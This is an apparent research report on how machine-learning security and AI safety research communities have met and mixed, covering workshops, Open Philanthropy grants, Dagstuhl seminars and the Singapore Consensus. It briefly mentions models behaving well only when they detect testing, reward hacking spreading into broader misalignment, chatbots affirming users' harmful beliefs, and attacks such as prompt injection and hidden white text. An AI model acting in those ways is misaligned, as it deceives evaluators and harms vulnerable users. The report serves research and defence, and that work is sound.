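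The workshop was not really the first, since Krakovna and her colleagues had tried something similar at the same conference two years before. On its site, the organisers say more modestly that they "aim to bridge the gap" (ICLR, 2021). They did look for safety researchers. ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021) asked for work on "AI safety for real-world deployment" and on "Futuristic concerns about AI safety", though the word "futuristic" may have discouraged people who considered their concerns urgent.

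The programme gives no titles for the nine invited talks, so this report groups the speakers by what they are known for. Six are known mainly for research on attacks and defences: Alina Oprea, David Wagner, Zico Kolter, Ben Zhao, Aleksander Madry and Aditi Raghunathan. Raquel Urtasun develops self-driving cars, where the main worry is accidents. Alan Yuille works on computer vision, and Christopher Ré works on data and machine-learning systems. None of the nine worked mainly on alignment. The participant closest to that field was Catherine Olsson, who sat on the second panel and investigated grants for Open Philanthropy, the workshop's sponsor.

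ICLR's list of *Accepted Papers* has 50 entries. Sorted by title, they fall into these groups.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, defences, privacy or ownership of models | 42 | 84% |
| Accidents or alignment | 4 | 8% |
| Reliability with no attacker | 3 | 6% |
| None of these | 1 | 2% |

Titles are a crude guide, and a few papers could fit in another category. A paper on faster neural network verification counts here as a defence, but verification can also help prevent accidents. Moving two or three papers would not change the overall pattern.

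All four papers on accidents or alignment concern agents that learn by trial and error. Two are about keeping such agents safe, and a third is about using importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Uesato and colleagues used, to estimate how an agent will perform. "Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents", the fourth, is the only one of the 50 papers whose title suggests alignment.

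Organisers of the workshop co-wrote three of these four papers. Ding Zhao co-wrote two, and Bo Li and Dawn Song co-wrote the one on moral scenarios. The fourth, on safe exploration, was by researchers at Fujitsu and Keio University. By comparison, organisers co-wrote five of the 42 papers on attacks, defences and privacy. The organisers were evidently interested in both subjects, but they attracted very little safety work from other people.

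By Krakovna's count, 8 of the 2019 workshop's 35 papers (23 per cent) were about alignment or safe reinforcement learning, compared with 8 per cent in 2021. Papers on adversarial examples and privacy made up 43 per cent of the 2019 total, or 57 per cent if papers on verification and other kinds of robustness also count as security. It probably mattered who sent out the invitations. Alignment researchers knew Krakovna, and security researchers were already submitting to workshops that mentioned robustness. But in 2021, few alignment researchers had a reason to write a four-page paper for a security audience.

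Both prizes in 2021 went to security research. The best paper proposed a method, meant to be both fair and robust, for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. RobustBench, the leaderboard of defences, received the honourable mention.

Later organisers seem to have remembered the series as one about security. ICLR's *Related Workshops*, a list from a 2023 workshop on backdoors, includes the 2017, 2020 and 2021 meetings and the 2019 one at ICML, but not Safe Machine Learning. It also leaves out the 2018 security workshop, so the omission of Safe Machine Learning may be an oversight.

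### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported at least four of these workshops under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, although only one of the four had AI safety among its stated aims.

The sums were small. Open Philanthropy recommended $6,771 for the 2017 workshop, a figure it updated in June 2020. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists an earlier amount of $2,539. The 2018 organisers thanked Open Philanthropy for a grant towards travel and a best-paper award but didn't state the amount. Open Philanthropy gave $3,500 for prizes at the 2020 workshop and, according to its records, $3,000 for the 2021 workshop. Half of the 2021 grant went to two prizes. If the remaining $1,500 paid for all 25 free conference registrations that the organisers gave out, that was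 $60 per registration.

Research grants were far larger. The table lists grants to individual researchers for work on adversarial robustness or machine-learning security, and each person's part in the workshops. The source for one grant is *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, an online database entry from Longterm Wiki.

| Researcher and university | Amount | Part in the workshops | Source |
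|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | Boneh organised in 2017 (Army) and 2019 (ICML), Tramèr in 2018, 2019 (ICML) and 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Spoke in 2017 (Army) and 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Spoke in 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Won a prize in 2017, spoke in 2020 and 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
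| Ludwig Schmidt, University of Washington | $730,000 | Spoke in 2017 (NIPS) | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | On the programme committee in 2018 and 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | $330,792 | Organised in 2020 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Organised in 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, second grant | $114,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
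| Aditi Raghunathan, UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Spoke in 2018 and 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total about $4.4 million, roughly 330 times the known spending on workshops. Xie's first grant dates from January 2021, and the first grants to Santurkar and Raghunathan date from that August. Most of the grants ran for three years. Steinhardt received $1,111,000 in December 2019, but Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes that money as also covering value learning and other subjects.

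Everyone in the table had some part in the workshops, but that does not show that anyone won a grant by attending one. The field was small, so a funder looking for its best researchers would have found the same people that workshop organisers did. Xie's first grant also came four months before the workshop he helped to organise.

Open Philanthropy explained most of these grants only by saying that the research was on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It gave its fullest explanation for the grant to Boneh and Tramèr, writing that security research probes the worst-case performance of models, and that this was a promising way to ensure that they do the right thing "in a generalizable way". It considered Tramèr a very strong PhD student and expected excellent security research to be very important for AI safety. It called the gift "a small nudge" and hoped that more money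 would move the field in a good direction.

The weak point of this reasoning is the word "generalizable", because protection against small changes to an image does not reliably extend to other attacks. The grants would therefore help AI safety mainly if the recipients also studied other kinds of attack. Open Philanthropy seems to have recognized this, since it used a $2,351 contract to reimburse Steinhardt and three colleagues for computing costs in a study of robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", attacks that the developer did not train against.

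Open Philanthropy also funded research that began from security engineering. It gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, where Gary McGraw planned to classify known attacks and analyse the risks in the design of a whole learning system. The stated hope was only to advance the field of machine-learning security, so the link to AI safety had to come from the general view that a stronger field would help.

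Governments were giving more money to the same researchers. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a National Science Foundation award to researchers at six universities, led by Pennsylvania State University. Six of the seven organisers of the Army workshop worked at those universities. The award alone was more than twice the total of the grants in the table, and the researchers planned to study fake content, the theft of models, and training methods that resist manipulation. Much of the research that Open Philanthropy wanted would have happened without its grants. They probably made the most difference for early-career researchers such as Tsipras and Xie, who had fewer other sources of funding.

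Open Philanthropy had spent millions of dollars on research into securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries, which it saw as a means to AI safety. A few years later it helped to fund NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, which excluded such research. The exclusion may reflect how NSF divides its budget between programmes more than any change of mind at Open Philanthropy, but a researcher supported by the earlier funding could have been ineligible for the NSF programme.

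### Where the participants went next

Many people from these workshops now work on AI safety. Madry went on to lead OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks. Kolter joined OpenAI's board, where he chairs the committee on safety and security. He is also studying why attacks on one model work on others, with money from a programme set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Carlini works at Anthropic, and Gleave leads FAR.AI. Tramèr and his student Javier Rando organised a competition to detect trojans, for which they received $25,000 in November 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support*.

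Some less prominent participants made similar moves. Xiangyu Qi had a paper on backdoors at the 2021 workshop and three years later was first author of *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Edoardo Debenedetti, who helped create RobustBench, later led the work on AgentDojo, the standard test of prompt injection.

Several of these people were interested in AI safety before the workshops. Steinhardt had written about it before he organised any of them, and Gleave presented his 2019 poster with Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of alignment research. The workshops therefore attracted people with an interest in safety, but may have had no effect on that interest.

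Language models are the most obvious other explanation. Once millions of people were using chatbots, researchers who knew how to attack classifiers had a new and more important target, and AI companies had reasons to hire them. People with no role in the workshops took up the same problems. Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, appears in none of the programmes. A list of successes also leaves out the many participants who kept working on image classifiers or moved to something else.

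A proper test would compare people who attended with similar people who did not, such as authors whose papers narrowly missed acceptance. The workshops were too small for this to work well; the 2021 workshop had 50 papers. Suppose 10 per cent of researchers in the field would have moved into AI safety anyway, and attending a workshop raised that to 15 per cent. That would be a large effect for a single day, but a study would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance.

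Open Philanthropy could justify funding the workshops with less certainty than that, because the three workshop grants of known size total $13,271, about 4 per cent of a typical three-year grant in the table. If the workshops had at least a one in 20 chance of producing as much useful safety research as a typical three-year grant, they were a reasonable bet. That calculation does not justify the $4.4 million for research, which has to be judged by what the recipients learned about robustness.

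## Meetings and institutions since 2022

Biggio and his co-organisers held their week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in July 2022, two years after cancelling it and four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of them, Pavel Laskov, helped run another seminar there in November 2025. The table compares the two seminars, using the reports by Biggio et al. and Günnemann et al.

| | July 2022 | November 2025 |
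|---|---|---|
| Title | Security of Machine Learning | Security and Privacy of Large Language Models |
| Participants | 24 | 40 |
| Employed by companies | 5 | 9 |
| Main questions | Which attacks and defences matter in practice? What would a theory of secure learning look like? Can anyone trust explanations of a model's decisions? | How secure are language models? How private are they? How else might they affect society? |
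| Working groups | Real-world relevance; malware detectors that learn without forgetting; explanations and security; the cost of an attack | Certifying AI systems; manipulation of people; privacy; peer review; mapping the attack surface; benchmarks for safety and security |

In 2022, safety was discussed mainly as a concept that practitioners confuse with security. In 2025, Eric Wong gave a talk called "Impossibility Results in AI Safety", and one working group focused on how language models might manipulate people, which requires no security breach. The group that mapped attack surfaces listed accidental actors as a source of threat, alongside insiders and hostile states. Kathrin Grosse reported that about a third of ordinary users admitted to jailbreaking their chatbots, mostly out of playfulness and curiosity, much like the bored users who baited Tay.

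Between 2022 and 2025, the list of participants changed less than the subject. Eight of the 24 people who attended in 2022 returned, and the share from companies stayed at about a fifth. In 2025 no participant listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer, and none came from an organisation devoted to AI safety, such as FAR.AI or METR. Some participants had moved towards safety themselves. Maksym Andriushchenko, for instance, helped to create RobustBench and later studied whether AI agents comply with harmful requests.

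The 2022 group on real-world relevance tried to explain why so many papers attack the same older image datasets. Researchers who attack a commercial product may face legal trouble or wait months for permission. If they succeed, the company fixes the flaw and nobody can repeat the experiment or improve on it, so few people cite the paper. The group's examples of such papers each had fewer than 60 citations.

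Some of the same people took up the complaint at SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which began in 2023. Nicolas Papernot, who had led several of the earlier workshops, chaired its first programme committee. That year's papers included "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", on the gap between research and practice, and five of its six authors had been at Dagstuhl the previous summer. SaTML gave the field its own conference, in contrast to workshops, which last a day and usually publish nothing permanent.

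### The 2025 group on benchmarks

Seven people at the 2025 seminar discussed how to test language models for safety and security. They classed jailbreaks as a safety problem and indirect prompt injections as a security problem, but proposed the same testing methods for both.

They described research on defences as a loop in which researchers specify a test, attack a system, invent a defence, and then break the defence with a new attack. Occasionally, researchers decide that the test had little to do with real systems and start again. Work on image classifiers went through the same loop, but the group argued that language models make it faster and the results harder to reproduce. A language model may be the target, part of the attack, part of the defence and the judge of the result. In each role it can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single run can easily miss an attack that works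 only some of the time.

Researchers can also replace any of these models with a newer one in minutes. If a defence then scores better, that may be because the new model is harder to attack or because its developer trained it on the test. The group pointed out that companies have an incentive to train on the test.

To get out of the loop, the group wanted researchers to aim for attacks that break defences in general and for defences that are secure by design, as CaMeL tries to be. It made six recommendations for the benchmarks themselves:

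- Run several adaptive versions of each attack, to allow for the models' randomness.
- Keep a benchmark's framework fixed but change its contents, so that developers cannot train on them, and keep publishing new benchmarks.
- Share standard software into which anyone can plug an attack or a defence.
- Find a small core of test cases that gives most of the information.
- Test single weak points as well as complete applications and agents.
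- Study what attackers can afford in money and time, and how noticeable an attack can be.

The fourth recommendation came from a quick check in which the group found that many cases in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together. Suppose 100 test cases fall into ten groups, and all the cases in a group always give the same result. A measured success rate of 50 per cent then has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, instead of the 5 points that 100 independent cases would give. Running ten cases, one from each group, would be just as informative as running all 100.

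Some of these aims are hard to combine. When Tramèr and his colleagues broke 13 defences in 2020, no single attack worked on all of them, which suggests that a general attack may be hard to build. They also noted that an attack tailored to one defence is a poor way to compare it with another. Changing a benchmark's contents also makes its scores harder to compare from year to year.

The 2022 group had agreed that the number of queries an attack needs would be a useful measure in most situations. Its members also observed that if a service bans suspicious accounts, the problem becomes the familiar one of detecting fake accounts. The 2025 group was more cautious. It welcomed research on attackers' budgets but warned against building artificial limits into benchmarks, because real attackers may have none. Limits on how visible an attack can be are especially awkward for text, because a model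 can easily read white lettering on a white page that a person cannot see.

### Agents bring new meetings

An AI agent that deletes a company's files does the same damage whether an attacker told it to or it misunderstood a request. Agents therefore give safety and security researchers a more obvious reason to meet than image classifiers did. NeurIPS hosted a workshop in 2023 on multi-agent security, which concerns the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. The organisers wanted to connect people working on cyber security, AI safety and AI governance, who they said had "limited platforms to share cross-cutting knowledge".

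Song, Wang and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, billed their workshop at ICLR in 2026 as the "first dedicated venue" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in real use. Dawn Song had also helped to organise the 2021 workshop, which its organisers had called a first attempt too. This time the response was much larger. The organisers received 235 submissions and expected more than 800 people, whereas the 2021 workshop had accepted 50 papers. (Submissions and accepted papers are different counts, so the growth is smaller than it looks.)

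The organisers planned a second edition for ICML in Seoul that summer. *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026) lists 12 topics in its call for papers, starting with "Agentic safety and alignment" and "Agent security, privacy, and robustness". Five years earlier, the organisers had asked for "futuristic concerns". Yoshua Bengio and Song were both listed as speakers. In their summary for ICML, the organisers said the work was urgent because people were already running online communities made up only of agents, with very little human oversight.

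A large number of submissions is evidence of interest in agents, but weaker evidence that the fields are mixing, because someone can write a good paper on prompt injection without having read anything about alignment.

Security researchers also held their own meetings on agents. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Autonomous AI Agents in Computer Security* (2026) describes a workshop that April for 25 people, nine of whom had been there in November. They planned to discuss how to measure an agent's security, and how the signs of a break-in would change if an AI agent rather than a person were directing it.

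Stanford's Real World AI Security conference, held over three days in June 2026, came closest to a shared programme. Dan Boneh, who had helped to organise the 2017 Army workshop, opened it. Most of the talks were about prompt injection, attacks on agents and the use of AI to find software flaws, and one reviewed the TrojAI programme. Two sessions on the last day were titled "Safety". In these, Giles Edkins and Joe Needham spoke about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, and Owain Evans spoke about emergent misalignment, in which narrow misbehaviour spreads to unrelated situations, as it did in Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking.

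Judging by their titles, only those two of the 29 scheduled talks came from alignment research. Their share, 7 per cent, was no larger than the 8 per cent of papers on accidents and alignment together at the 2021 workshop.

Security and AI safety researchers can learn from each other about evaluation awareness. At Dagstuhl in 2022, Nedim Šrndić described how analysts run a suspicious program in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, to see what it does. Some malware behaves harmlessly there and attacks only when it reaches a real machine. A language model that behaves well only when it detects a test poses much the same problem, though it may do this without anyone having programmed it to. Malware analysts have years of experience making sandboxes look like ordinary computers.

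### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government, test models for demonstrable risks such as help with cyberattacks and weapons, and examine foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

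One interpretation is that these changes have brought the two fields closer together. Both governments now handle attacks on AI systems and dangerous uses of them together, and some of the resulting work has been widely useful. The British institute took part in the 250-document poisoning study, and both institutes helped run the 2026 prompt-injection competition. CAISI and NIST also started an initiative on standards for AI agents that year, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

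The other reading is that governments have narrowed safety to harms that someone causes deliberately. Casper and Mindermann list suicides among psychologically vulnerable people whose chatbots had confirmed or supported their harmful beliefs. No attacker was involved, and the harm came from a system that had learned to please users. An institute that looks for terrorists, criminals and foreign agents could easily overlook such harm, as well as unfair decisions about loans or jobs.

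The British institute kept working on accidents after it was renamed. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which deals with failures that can happen without an attacker. It did drop bias, which many people count as a safety problem. The American change went further, because the new centre also has to help industry and promote innovation, and an evaluator with those duties may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. Japan's and South Korea's institutes still had "Safety" in their names in 2026.

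### The Singapore Consensus

Casper and Mindermann's document came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. They came from AI developers, government institutes, universities and campaigning organisations, and tried to agree on which technical AI safety research matters most. The document covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes self-driving cars and attacks on them such as altered stop signs.

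Security appears throughout the list of priorities. Casper and Mindermann define a robust system as one that behaves as intended both on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to make it fail, so the term covers accidents and attacks. They say that people and automated attacks can still consistently get past the safeguards on the best models. Their main example is a 2025 competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems, though this figure means little without the number of failed attempts. They call adversarial training a standard but flawed defence, and say that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes.

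Casper and Mindermann treat models with published weights as a separate problem. They estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or to remove it later by unlearning. In one study, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later retraining as methods applied after the initial training did. The best unlearning methods withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and Mindermann want developers to try retraining a model for harm before releasing it, and say that few do.

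Another priority is to allow outside scrutiny of models while preserving secrecy. Ideally, an evaluator would test a model without being able to read its weights, which protects against theft. The developer would not learn which tests the evaluator ran, and so could not train on them, which was one of the Dagstuhl group's complaints. Casper and Mindermann say that the methods exist but still need engineering work, and that it is unclear how much access each kind of test requires.

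A companion report in the same document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Several come directly from computer security, including least privilege, audit trails and resilience to attack. The principle of traceable identity partly addresses the confused deputy problem. An agent should use its own credentials rather than the user's, and these should prove which agent it is, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. A bank could then refuse a payment that the customer had never authorised the agent to make, even if a hostile email had led the agent to attempt it. The credentials would not help if the customer had allowed the agent to pay anyone.

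Consensus documents tend to leave out whatever their contributors could not agree on, and this one provides no funding. It is good evidence that people who work on AI safety now regard attacks as part of their subject. It does not show whether security researchers feel the same about alignment, because few of them helped to write it.

### How far have the communities mixed?

Participant lists suggest that security researchers and AI safety researchers still mostly attend different meetings. None of the 72 people who attended the three Dagstuhl meetings of 2022, 2025 and 2026 is listed as a contributor to the Singapore Consensus. Five of them attended all three meetings. The lack of overlap is partly because most of Dagstuhl's guests work in Europe and many of those in Singapore were officials or company staff. A few people connect the two groups. Song and Adam Gleave contributed in Singapore,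 as did Matthew Jagielski of Anthropic, who worked on the poisoning of web-scale datasets.

Researchers on the two sides cite each other's work more often than they meet. Casper and Mindermann cite Andriushchenko's research on harmful agents and a survey of multi-agent security by Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was at Dagstuhl in April 2026. The Dagstuhl group on benchmarks cites a paper on jailbreaks that Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote and HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Researchers from both sides wrote HarmBench, including Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Bo Li, one of the organisers of the 2021 workshop.

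Joint papers and citations across the whole literature would be a better measure than a few guest lists, but counting them requires deciding who belongs to which field. Nicholas Carlini, for example, is a security researcher at Anthropic, a company that says it exists to make AI safe. A paper he writes with Florian Tramèr, a professor, is ordinary security research if a study sorts people by training, but a collaboration between an AI safety company and a university security group if it sorts them by employer.
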